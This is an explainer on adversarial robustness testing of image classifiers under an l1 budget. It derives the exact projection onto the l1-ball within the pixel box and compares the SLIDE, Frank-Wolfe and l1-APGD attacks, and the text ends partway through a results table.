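# Adaptive-step gradient attacks for testing l1 robustness, and how gradient masking misleads weaker tests

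## What an l1 robustness test measures

An l1 robustness test measures how often an image classifier still gives the right answer when an attacker may change the image, as long as the absolute changes to all the pixel values add up to no more than a fixed budget, written ε. The test is part of the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system err. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give three reasons for running such tests: a real adversary may attack the system, its worst-case behaviour may differ greatly from its average behaviour, and adversarial errors show how far machine perception still is from human perception.

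### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image enters a classifier as a list of d numbers, its coordinates, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier turns the list into one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's decision. Training and attacking both need a finer measure of error than right or wrong, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. For an image x with correct class y, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it directly in terms of the logits:

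$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The loss is close to zero when the correct logit is far larger than the others, and it grows as another logit gets closer. For example, if three classes have logits 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is about 0.17. If a change to the image moves the logits to 1.5, 2 and 0, the loss rises to about 1.05 and the decision switches to the second class.

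An adversarial example is a changed image x + δ that lies within a permitted set and receives a decision other than y. The permitted set is the threat model. (Carlini and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover the attacker's goals and knowledge as well.) For l1 tests, Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, define it as the set of valid images within l1 distance ε of the original:

$$S = \{\, z \in [0,1]^d : \|z - x\|_1 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

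Requiring every coordinate to stay between 0 and 1 changes the shape of the region an attack has to search.

### Three ways to measure a change

The l1 norm of a change to an input is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute value. Suppose an attacker can either raise one coordinate by 0.5, lower another by 0.3 and raise a third by 0.1, or raise nine coordinates by 0.1 each. Both changes have an l1 norm of 0.9, but the first has a larger l2 norm (about 0.59, compared with 0.3) and a larger l∞ norm (0.5, compared with 0.1).

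| Change | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, −0.3, +0.1 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| +0.1 on nine coordinates | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

An l1 budget limits the total change an attacker can make to an input, but not where the change goes. Two attackers can therefore use the same l1 budget even if only one of them keeps every individual change within an l∞ limit of 0.2.

### What a budget of 12 permits

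Most l1 experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten categories. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3072. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) tested with budgets of 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 0.03 for l∞. Their l1 budget of 12 has since become the usual value.

With ε = 12, an attacker can change any twelve coordinates to any values between 0 and 1, because no coordinate can move by more than 1. That is enough to turn four of the image's 1,024 pixels from black to white. A mid-grey coordinate can move by at most 0.5, so the same budget can push 24 of them to 0 or 1. The attacker can also spread the budget evenly over the whole image, which moves each coordinate by 0.0039, slightly less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

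The common l∞ budget of 8/255 lets every coordinate change by about 0.031 at once. Over 3,072 coordinates, this adds up to a total l1 change of 96.38, which *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) compares with the usual l1 budget of 12. An l1 attacker who changed coordinates by 8/255 each would use up that budget after about 382 of them, an eighth of the image. Neither threat model contains the other, because the l∞ attacker can make eight times the total change, while the l1 attacker can change a single coordinate about 32 times as much.

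Scores at different budgets are not comparable. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used a budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, on CIFAR-10. The model that Croce and Hein trained for l1 robustness had an accuracy of 70.6% when they attacked it at a budget of 8, and 60.3% at a budget of 12.

In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to any single coordinate and reran standard l1 attacks at a budget of 4. Against an ordinary, undefended CIFAR-10 network, l1-APGD (a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size) succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. They also measured the effective number of changed coordinates, which is the squared l1 norm divided by the squared l2 norm; for the two changes in the table above,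 it is 2.3 and 9. When they compared attacks of equal l1 size, the cap lowered the median peak change from 0.31 to 0.06 and raised the effective number from 37 to 90. On this network, then, the concentration came largely from how the attack works and was rarely needed for success.

Against a network trained to resist l∞ attacks, however, every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried reduced the number of successful l1-APGD attacks by more than 5%. An older attack, SLIDE, kept its success rate under a loose cap of 64/255. Plausibly, l∞ training had already made the network resistant to many small, spread-out changes, so successful attacks depended more on large local ones.

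### Why sparse changes need a test of their own

A change that leaves nearly all of an image untouched should not alter what the image shows, and a classifier that fails on it has a weakness that l∞ tests can miss. Sharma and Chen (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-Based Adversarial Examples*, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The model they attacked had been trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They built examples on undefended networks, using an attack that penalises the l1 norm, and tested them on the defended model. At one setting, 94.5% of the examples fooled it, with an average l1 size of 34 and an average largest pixel change of 0.97. A tuned l∞ attack reached 99.9%, but its changes had an average l1 size of 270 and covered the digits in visible noise.

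Tramèr and Boneh showed why robustness in one norm need not carry over to another. In their toy task, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with a fixed probability, and d weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. A classifier that reads only the strong feature withstands any l∞ change below 1, but an l1 attacker allowed a total change of 2 can reverse that feature. If a classifier instead sums the weak features, reversing the sum takes a total change that grows with $\sqrt{d}$, which is beyond the l1 attacker's limit. An l∞ attacker, however, can shift every weak feature by only 2η so that together they indicate the wrong label. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can have an error rate below 50%, averaged over the two attackers, which is no better than a constant guess.

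They warn that such distributions are much simpler than real data, and on CIFAR-10 the conflict was milder. A network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image kept 61.1% accuracy against both, compared with the 66.2% that would have been possible without any trade-off. Training on l∞ alone protects poorly against sparse changes. The l∞-trained network of Maini and colleagues had 50.7% accuracy against l∞ attacks and 16.0% against l1 attacks with ε = 12. Croce and Hein tested another l∞-trained network with stronger attacks, and its accuracy fell from 88.7% on unaltered images to 4.9%.

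Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that available benchmarks leave out robustness to sparse changes. The l1 threat model is also a simplification, since real attackers need not limit the sum of pixel differences. Carlini and colleagues defend such norm-based models by arguing that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, though success under them does not guarantee robustness to realistic attacks.

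### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

To find an adversarial example, an attack usually looks for the point in the threat model where the loss is highest. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation; an attack climbs.) The weights of the network stay fixed, and the image is the thing that changes. Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It gives, for each coordinate, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss.
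2. Take a step of size η in a direction s derived from that gradient.
3. If the step has left the threat model, return to the nearest point inside it. This return is the projection, $P_S$.

In one line, with g as the gradient at the current image:

$$x^{(t+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(t)} + \eta \, s(g^{(t)})\big)$$

The direction s depends on the norm. For l∞, the best small step moves every coordinate by the same amount, according to the sign of its gradient, and projection onto the l∞-ball clips each coordinate. For l1, the textbook step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, so progress across 3,072 coordinates is slow. Plain PGD keeps η constant. Because the loss surface has many separate peaks, attackers often start from a random point near the image and run the loop several times.

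The same loop can serve as a training method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed robust training as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x+\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner problem is the attack, and the outer one adjusts the weights θ so that the attacked images produce a low loss. In adversarial training, PGD attacks each batch of training images, and the network then learns from the attacked versions with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth losses when the attack finds the true maximum. Real networks meet neither condition, since their losses have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The method has still worked well in practice, but its quality depends on the attack. If the attack misses part of the threat model,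 the network isn't trained against those perturbations.

### Attacks with and without gradients

PGD needs access to the network's weights to compute gradients, while gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs. Some propose a change to the input, compute the loss from the class scores, and keep the change if the loss goes up. Others use only the final label and search along the boundary between two classes, which takes many more queries.

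Gradient-free attacks have less information than gradient-based ones, so they should normally find fewer adversarial examples. Croce and Hein found this on their l1-trained network at ε = 12, where accuracy was 61.3% after 100 iterations of l1-APGD and 71.8% after 5,000 queries of Square Attack, a gradient-free method based on random search. If a gradient-free attack finds more, the likely cause is gradient masking, where a network's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist.

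### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust on that image, because anyone can check that the adversarial example is within the l1 budget and that the classifier mislabels it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that an attack can fail either because no adversarial example lies within the budget or because the attack was too weak to find one. An evaluator cannot tell which is true from the failure alone.

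Checking every possible perturbation is infeasible. On a CIFAR-10 image there are about $10^{33}$ ways to choose twelve coordinates, even before choosing how far to move each one. For some networks, a proof can guarantee that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of a particular image, which gives a lower bound on robustness. These proofs mostly require networks built for the purpose, and Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 that the best networks without proofs often had much higher estimated robustness. According to *NERO-Net* (2026), attacking the model remains standard practice because computing robustness exactly is usually intractable.

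The usual score is robust accuracy: the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Since every missed adversarial example counts in the classifier's favour, the score can err in only one direction:

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy}$$

The inequality holds for the images in the test. Many l1 studies use 1,000 images, which adds sampling uncertainty of about ±3 percentage points when the score is near 50%. Evaluators can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If 550 of 1,000 images survive one attack and a second attack breaks 50 of those, the bound drops from 55% to 50%, even if the second attack is weaker on average.

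Published scores show how much the upper bound can change for the same network. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network against l∞ changes of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. For l1, Maini and colleagues reported 54.0% at ε = 12 for a network trained on several kinds of attack at once, and Croce and Hein later lowered the figure to 46.8%. The earlier figure was a valid but looser upper bound. Loose bounds also make defences harder to compare. If one network scores five points above another under a single attack, it may be more robust, or the attack may have worked less well on it.

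## The allowed region and the exact projection onto it

When a PGD step takes the image outside the threat model, a projection brings it back, so a poor projection weakens the attack. For l1, the projected image must lie in $S = B_1(x,\epsilon) \cap [0,1]^d$, the part of the l1-ball around the original image $x$ that falls inside the box.

### Why the box matters most for l1

In three dimensions the l1-ball is an octahedron with the image at its centre. In d dimensions it has 2d corners, and at each corner the whole budget goes into a single coordinate. The ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 corners, and with ε = 12 all of them lie outside the box, because no coordinate can move by more than 1.

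The box restricts the l2 and l∞ threat models much less than the l1 model at their usual budgets. With an l2 budget of 0.5, any coordinate can change by the full budget in at least one direction, since a value between 0 and 1 is always at least 0.5 from one end. With an l∞ budget of 8/255, the box affects only coordinates that start within 8/255 of 0 or 1. Croce and Hein also attribute the difference to the size of the l1 budget.

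The way the budget works matters too. An l∞ attacker has a separate limit for each coordinate, and the box only tightens some of those limits:

$$\max(-\epsilon, -x_i) \;\le\; \delta_i \;\le\; \min(\epsilon, 1 - x_i)$$

An l1 attacker has one budget for all coordinates. If the box constraint stops one coordinate early, the unused budget can go to others, and a correct projection must account for this.

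As a shortcut, many attacks project onto the norm ball and then clip each coordinate to between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the shortcut is exact for l∞ in either order. For l2, both orders always give a valid point but not always the nearest one, and clipping first came much closer in their tests. For l1, the shortcut can leave most of the perturbation budget unused.

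### Frank-Wolfe attacks

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) wanted an l1 attack that respected the box but considered the projection "a complicated operation". They instead used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimisation method that needs no projection. They used it again in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), where they criticised earlier l1 attacks for relying on heuristics.

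Each round of their attack starts by ranking the coordinates by the size of their gradients. It moves the top-ranked coordinates all the way to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out, and the last one gets whatever is left. This gives the point $\hat{x}^{(t)}$ in S that the current gradient favours most. The attack then averages it with the earlier result:

$$x^{(t)} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{t}\right) x^{(t-1)} + \tfrac{1}{t}\, \hat{x}^{(t)}$$

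S is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the average always stays in S. *SAIF* (2022), which applied Frank-Wolfe to sparse attacks, calls this the method's key advantage.

However, the averaging limits the influence of the latest gradient. After the 50 rounds that Kang and colleagues used for testing, the result is the plain mean of 50 extreme points, so the latest gradient accounts for only 2% of it. Tramèr and Boneh reported that SLIDE, their fixed-step attack, outperformed this Frank-Wolfe attack, even though SLIDE used the shortcut.

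Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, found Frank-Wolfe stronger than plain PGD at tiny l1 budgets. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with ε = 64/255, about 2% of the usual budget, ten rounds of Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 92.1%, compared with 94.2% for ten rounds of PGD. Frank-Wolfe changed about three coordinates, while PGD spread the small budget over nearly all 3,072. They left the box out of their constraint and did not test SLIDE or l1-APGD, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods compare at ε = 12.

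### Deriving the exact projection

Let u be the point an attack reaches before projection. Its projection is the point of S that is nearest to u in ordinary Euclidean distance:

$$P_S(u) = \arg\min_{z} \|u - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x\|_1 \le \epsilon, \;\; z \in [0,1]^d$$

(Croce and Hein's paper prints "arg max" here, although their solution minimises the distance.)

The nearest point never moves a coordinate away from u, so the only question is how far each coordinate should go from $x_i$ towards $u_i$. Write $a_i = |u_i - x_i|$ for the full distance and $w_i$ for the part of it that the projection keeps. The box caps $w_i$ at the room available in that direction:

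$$\gamma_i = \begin{cases} 1 - x_i & \text{if } u_i > x_i \\ x_i & \text{if } u_i < x_i \end{cases}$$

A coordinate with $u_i = x_i$ stays where it is. For the rest, the problem becomes

$$\min_{w} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} (a_i - w_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w_i \le \gamma_i, \;\; \sum_i w_i \le \epsilon$$

Only the budget constraint links the coordinates to one another. Croce and Hein give it a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which works like a price for each unit of budget. Once the price is set, every coordinate has a small problem of its own: minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}(a_i - w_i)^2 + \lambda w_i$ between 0 and $\gamma_i$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w_i = a_i - \lambda$, and the two limits cut off any value outside the range:

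$$w_i = \max\{0, \; \min\{a_i - \lambda, \; \gamma_i\}\}$$

The projection shortens every coordinate's movement by the same amount λ. A coordinate that had moved by less than λ returns to its original value, and one that would still be outside the box after the subtraction is set to the box's edge. The projected point has coordinates $x_i + \mathrm{sign}(u_i - x_i)\, w_i$, where $w_i$ is the size of the remaining movement.

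It remains to find λ. If clipping u to the box already brings the total change down to ε or less, λ is 0. Otherwise the total must use the budget exactly:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \max\{0, \; \min\{a_i - \lambda, \; \gamma_i\}\} = \epsilon$$

As λ increases, the left side falls continuously from more than ε to zero, so the equation has a solution.

### Finding λ by sorting

As λ grows from zero, a capped coordinate stays at its cap until λ reaches $a_i - \gamma_i$. It then shrinks at the same rate as λ grows, and it reaches zero at $\lambda = a_i$. The total is therefore a chain of straight segments, with bends only at these values. Croce and Hein's algorithm looks for the segment that crosses ε:

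1. Compute the total at λ = 0, and count the coordinates with $0 < a_i \le \gamma_i$, which start to shrink as soon as λ rises above 0. Call this number M.
2. Sort the positive bend values in ascending order.
3. Go through the list. Between two neighbouring bends, the total falls by M times the gap. M goes up by one at each $a_i - \gamma_i$ and down by one at each $a_i$.
4. Stop at the segment where the total reaches ε. If that segment begins at $\lambda_0$ with a total of T, then $\lambda = \lambda_0 + (T - \epsilon)/M$.

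Sorting takes the most time, so the exact projection runs in O(d log d) time, the same order as projecting onto the l1-ball alone. For a CIFAR-10 image, the list to sort has at most 6,144 values. In Croce and Hein's timings, 100 iterations on 1,000 images took about 27 seconds for l1-APGD, which uses the exact projection, and 25 seconds for SLIDE. The Frank-Wolfe attack of Kang and colleagues avoids the projection but also sorts the coordinates in every round, so it saved little work.

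Implementations should follow the proof in Croce and Hein's appendix, which sorts in ascending order. Their printed pseudocode sorts in descending order and reverses the two updates to M, but its starting values and stopping test only make sense for an ascending list.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, had already derived the same formula, as Croce and Hein acknowledge. They find λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain it. Each halving needs one pass over the coordinates, and twenty of them shrink the interval about a million-fold. (Their paper also presents an attack called APGD, but it is an alternating method for attacking several networks or images at once and has no connection with Auto-PGD.)

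### What the shortcut loses

The shortcut subtracts a common amount from each coordinate too, but it ignores the caps when choosing that amount:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \max\{0, \; a_i - \lambda_1\} = \epsilon$$

It therefore spends budget on movement outside the box, and the clipping step then deletes that movement without giving the budget back.

In a three-coordinate example, the image is x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the budget is ε = 0.4, and a step ends at u = (1.7, 0.9, 0.5). The coordinates of u differ from those of x by 0.8, 0.4 and 0. To stay within [0, 1], the first coordinate of x can increase by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.5.

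Projecting onto the l1-ball subtracts 0.4 from each distance and leaves a change of (0.4, 0, 0). This puts the first coordinate at 1.3, so clipping it to 1 cuts its change to 0.1. The final change is (0.1, 0, 0), which uses a quarter of the budget.

The exact method starts from the capped distances, 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 0.5, or 0.1 over the budget. Only the second coordinate is below its cap, so M = 1 and λ = 0.1. The first coordinate would still move by 0.7 without its cap, so it stays at the edge of the box, and the second moves by 0.3. The result, (0.1, 0.3, 0), uses the whole budget.

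| Method | Change to the image | Total change | Distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the l1-ball, then clip | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Clip, then project onto the l1-ball | (0.05, 0.35, 0) | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.3, 0) | 0.4 | 0.71 |

Clipping first also uses the whole budget here, but it takes 0.05 away from the first coordinate, even though that coordinate of u was already far outside the box. The result is in the allowed region but slightly farther from u than the exact projection is.

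Croce and Hein proved that the loss can only go one way. With A(u) as the result of the shortcut, their Lemma 2.1 states that for every u

$$\|P_S(u) - x\|_1 \;\ge\; \|A(u) - x\|_1$$

If the projection onto the l1-ball lies inside the box, the shortcut and the exact projection give the same point. If it lies outside, clipping removes part of the change, so the shortcut's total change is below ε. The exact projection either has a total change of ε or, when λ = 0, moves every coordinate at least as far as the shortcut does. Its total change is therefore at least as large as the shortcut's. It is strictly larger whenever u lies outside the l1-ball, the projection of u onto the ball lies outside the box, and the exact projection has a total change of ε.

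The shortcut still returns only valid points, because clipping moves coordinates back towards the image. The resulting robust accuracy is therefore still an upper bound, though a looser one. The shortcut can also return any point in S, since it leaves points already in S unchanged. But attacks usually reach the outer parts of S by stepping outside it, and the shortcut pulls those steps back too far. Croce and Hein expect the highest losses to lie on the outer faces of S, so falling short there harms the attack most.

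### How much the projection matters in practice

Croce and Hein simulated single attack steps to see how large the loss becomes in many dimensions. They drew images uniformly at random from the box, projected random noise onto S to get a starting point, and added a step of total size ε spread equally over k coordinates. For each k they averaged 100 samples. The exact projection stayed at the edge of the l1-ball, while the shortcut landed far inside it for steps that changed fewer than 50 coordinates.

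SLIDE falls in that range, since by default it changes about 31 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image at a time. With ε = 12, a simulated step moves each of them by 0.39, which often takes it past 0 or 1. But the simulation probably overstates the loss for SLIDE itself. In Croce and Hein's experiments, SLIDE's steps had a total size of 3.06, or about 0.1 per coordinate. SLIDE also skips any coordinate already at 0 or 1 if its gradient points out of the box.

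Croce and Hein then changed only the projection in complete attacks. They ran two older attacks, SLIDE and the PGD attack of Maini and colleagues, and two versions of l1-APGD, each for 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The targets were their own l1-trained network and an l2-trained one. In almost every case the exact projection led to a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy, especially on the l2-trained network. The older attacks improved slightly and l1-APGD improved a lot, plausibly because its steps can be as large as the whole budget. Croce and Hein published the comparison as curves, so the size of each gain is hard to determine precisely.

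The same problem arises with the gradient-free Square Attack. Its l2 version builds each candidate on the surface of the ball and then clips it to the box, but this approach worked poorly for l1. The l1 version makes each candidate change three times larger and projects the result exactly onto S.

Even with the exact projection, two older gradient attacks, SLIDE and the one by Maini and colleagues, soon stopped improving and remained weaker than l1-APGD, so their original projection explains only part of their weakness.

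## Which coordinates each step should change

The older attacks are also weaker because of the steps they take before projecting. Each PGD step uses a gradient with 3,072 entries to change the image, and it can change many coordinates slightly or a few coordinates by a large amount.

### The steepest step in each norm

Near the current image, a small change δ raises the loss by roughly the gradient of each coordinate times its movement, added up:

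$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The sum on the right is the linear gain. Steepest ascent picks the change of size η that maximizes this gain, and that change depends on how the threat model measures size.

Under l∞, no coordinate can move by more than η, so each term is at most $\eta |g_i|$. Moving every coordinate by η in the direction of its gradient's sign reaches all of these limits at once. Under l2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to $\eta \|g\|_2$, and a change proportional to the gradient reaches that limit. For l1, the limit comes from the largest gradient entry:

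$$\sum_i g_i \delta_i \;\le\; \max_j |g_j| \sum_i |\delta_i| \;\le\; \eta \max_j |g_j|$$

Any movement in a coordinate with a smaller gradient brings the gain below this limit. The best l1 step therefore puts everything into the coordinate with the largest gradient. For a gradient of (5, 3, 2) and η = 1, the three steps are:

| Norm | Steepest step | Linear gain |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | (1, 1, 1) | 10 |
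| l2 | (0.81, 0.49, 0.32) | 6.16 |
| l1 | (1, 0, 0) | 5 |

The one-coordinate step makes l1 PGD very slow. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, but uses only one of the gradient's entries. A hundred steps can therefore change at most 100 of the 3,072 coordinates. Maini and colleagues point out that the attack can also get stuck. A coordinate that has reached 0 or 1 may still have the largest gradient, so the attack keeps trying to move it and the box constraint keeps undoing the move.

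### How SLIDE spreads each step

Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE, short for Sparse l1 Descent, to change many coordinates at once. It keeps the usual PGD loop and turns each gradient into a step as follows:

1. Ignore the coordinates that the box blocks.
2. Find a chosen percentile of the absolute gradient values, and keep the coordinates at or above it. The default for CIFAR-10 is the 99th percentile, so the update fraction k is 0.01.
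3. Replace each kept gradient entry by its sign, +1 or −1, and set the rest to zero.
4. Divide by the number of kept coordinates, so that the direction has an l1 norm of 1, and multiply by the step size.

SLIDE moves all the kept coordinates by the same amount, even if one has a gradient ten times larger than another. Its linear gain is therefore the step size times the average absolute gradient of the kept coordinates, whereas the gain of a one-coordinate step is the step size times the maximum absolute gradient. SLIDE gains less per unit of movement but makes progress on many coordinates. The actual difference in gain is smaller than these formulas imply, because the box limits how far one coordinate can move. At ε = 12, a SLIDE step moves 3.06 in total, of which a single coordinate could use at most 1.

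Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE with several percentile settings on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and tracked the loss for up to 1,000 steps. With a suitable percentile, SLIDE raised the loss far more than one-coordinate PGD did.

At each step, the attack of Maini and colleagues draws a random whole number between 5 and 20, selects that many coordinates with the largest gradients, and divides the step size equally among them. It skips coordinates that cannot move further in the direction of their gradient. On CIFAR-10 the step size was 1, so each selected coordinate moved by between 0.05 and 0.2. Starting from the original image, this attack needs at least twelve steps to use a budget of 12, while SLIDE needs four. Maini and colleagues used 50 steps in training and 100 in testing, and found that randomizing the number of coordinates helped reduce gradient masking. But this number does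 not depend on the image or the gradient.

### The steepest step inside the box

Tramèr and Boneh chose denser steps for efficiency. Croce and Hein showed that the box gives a second reason: once the step has to stay between 0 and 1, the steepest l1 step itself usually changes many coordinates. They maximise the same linear gain over the real threat model:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_i g_i \delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_1 \le \epsilon, \;\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

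As in the projection, $\gamma_i$ is the distance from coordinate i to the edge of the box, but here it is measured in the direction of the gradient. Each unit of budget spent on coordinate i adds $|g_i|$ to the gain, up to $\gamma_i$ units. Moving budget from one coordinate to another with a larger $|g_i|$ raises the gain, as long as the second coordinate still has room. The best step therefore moves each coordinate to the edge of the box in turn, starting with the largest $|g_i|$, until the budget runs out.

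Proposition 2.2 of Croce and Hein states this as a formula. Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ list the coordinates from the largest absolute gradient to the smallest, and let m be the smallest number for which the first m rooms add up to at least ε. Then

$$\delta^*_{\pi_i} = \mathrm{sign}(g_{\pi_i}) \cdot \begin{cases} \gamma_{\pi_i} & \text{if } i < m \\ \epsilon - \sum_{j<m} \gamma_{\pi_j} & \text{if } i = m \\ 0 & \text{if } i > m \end{cases}$$

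The printed proposition states the ordering in reverse, but its proof sorts from largest to smallest. The Frank-Wolfe attack of Kang and colleagues solves the same problem in each round.

For example, suppose an image x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) has gradient (5, 3, 2) and the budget is ε = 1. All three gradient entries are positive, so the coordinates can increase by at most 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 before reaching 1. The first coordinate uses 0.1 of the budget and the second uses 0.5, which leaves 0.4 for the third. The linear gain is 5 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.8.

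The one-coordinate step would move the first coordinate from 0.9 to 1.9. Clipping cuts this to 1, so the change is 0.1 and the gain is 0.5. Equal moves, as in SLIDE, come out between the two:

| Step of total size 1 | Change after clipping | Budget used | Linear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient only | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Equal moves on the top two | (0.1, 0.5, 0) | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Equal moves on all three | (0.1, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.77 | 2.17 |
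| Steepest step inside the box | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | 1 | 2.8 |

The exact projection would not improve the first three rows. It can save budget for coordinates that the step moved, but it never moves a coordinate that the step did not move, or moves one further than the step did.

### How many coordinates the steepest step changes

The number m depends on the image and the gradient. To find its average, Croce and Hein assume that pixel values are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. The room $\gamma_i$ is then also uniformly random between 0 and 1, whichever way the gradient points, and m is the number of these random values that must be added for the total to reach ε.

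The count exceeds n exactly when the first n numbers, $U_1, \dots, U_n$, add up to less than ε. Adding these probabilities gives the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[m] = \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} P(U_1 + \dots + U_n < \epsilon)$$

With ε = 1, the terms are 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6 and so on, and they add up to about 2.72. With ε = 12, the sum is about 24.67. The count is close to 2(ε + 1/3), which also gives about 24.67 for ε = 12, because each number averages 0.5 and the last one takes the total past ε by about 1/3 on average. Croce and Hein suggest 2ε as a practical guide.

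Their Proposition 2.3 also gives a simple lower bound, valid for budgets up to (d − 1)/2:

$$\mathbb{E}[m] \;\ge\; \frac{\lfloor 3\epsilon \rfloor + 1}{2}$$

For ε = 12 this is 18.5. In the proof, the first 13 terms of the sum all equal 1, because twelve or fewer numbers below 1 cannot add up to 12. The next 12 terms are at least 1/2 each, because the sum of n such numbers has a median of n/2, which is at most 12 for n up to 24. Together these terms contribute at least 19, slightly more than the formula gives.

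Real images do not have uniformly random pixels, so 24.7 is only a rough guide. On a mid-grey image, every coordinate has a room of 0.5, and the best step changes exactly 24 coordinates. If every coordinate is 0 or 1, each room is also 0 or 1, and the best step changes only 12. If the coordinates with the largest gradients all have a room of 0.1, it changes 120. The calculation also assumes a step from the original image, but the rooms change as the attack moves pixels. Even so, when Croce and Hein let their attack choose the number of coordinates on real CIFAR-10 images, its late steps changed around 2ε coordinates on average, with some variation between networks.

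### Why the first steps should be denser

A step that changes 25 coordinates is best if the loss is linear and the attack takes only one step. With 100 steps on a real network, neither condition holds. At 25 coordinates per step, 100 steps can make only 2,500 coordinate changes, fewer than the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, and many of those steps would change the same coordinates repeatedly. Croce and Hein therefore considered updates of this size too slow for the short runs evaluators normally use.

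The gradient is also reliable only near the point where the attack computed it. A total movement of 12 spread over 25 coordinates changes each by about 0.48, nearly half the range of a pixel value. Spread over 614 coordinates, a fifth of the image, it changes each by about 0.02. The loss is more likely to be close to linear over these smaller changes, and the attack computes a new gradient before it has changed any one coordinate much.

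Finished perturbations also tend to be less concentrated than the linear calculation implies. With a budget of 4, the steepest step on a random image would change about nine coordinates, but Shirian and colleagues measured an effective number of 37 for l1-APGD at that budget.

But if updates stay dense, the attack can stall once the perturbation uses the whole budget. Suppose a step increases the change to each altered coordinate by the same amount. If none of them reaches the edge of the box, the projection subtracts exactly that amount from each, and the attack is back where it started. To make progress at this stage, a step must change some coordinates more than others. l1-APGD therefore starts by updating a fifth of the coordinates at each step and reduces the number as the attack goes on.

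### Testing fixed values of k

Croce and Hein tested whether one well-chosen k could make SLIDE as strong as l1-APGD. They ran SLIDE with five values of k on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 steps, 1,000 test images and ε = 12. The table gives the robust accuracy of five of the twelve networks. The number after SLIDE is roughly how many coordinates each step changed:

| Network | SLIDE, 3 | SLIDE, 9 | SLIDE, 31 | SLIDE, 92 | SLIDE, 307 | l1-APGD |
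|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with l1-APGD | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained on l1, l2 and l∞ attacks (average loss) | 71.7% | 64.4% | 53.8% | 51.8% | 64.7% | 50.4% |
| Trained on l2 attacks | 47.0% | 37.6% | 32.3% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 27.1% |
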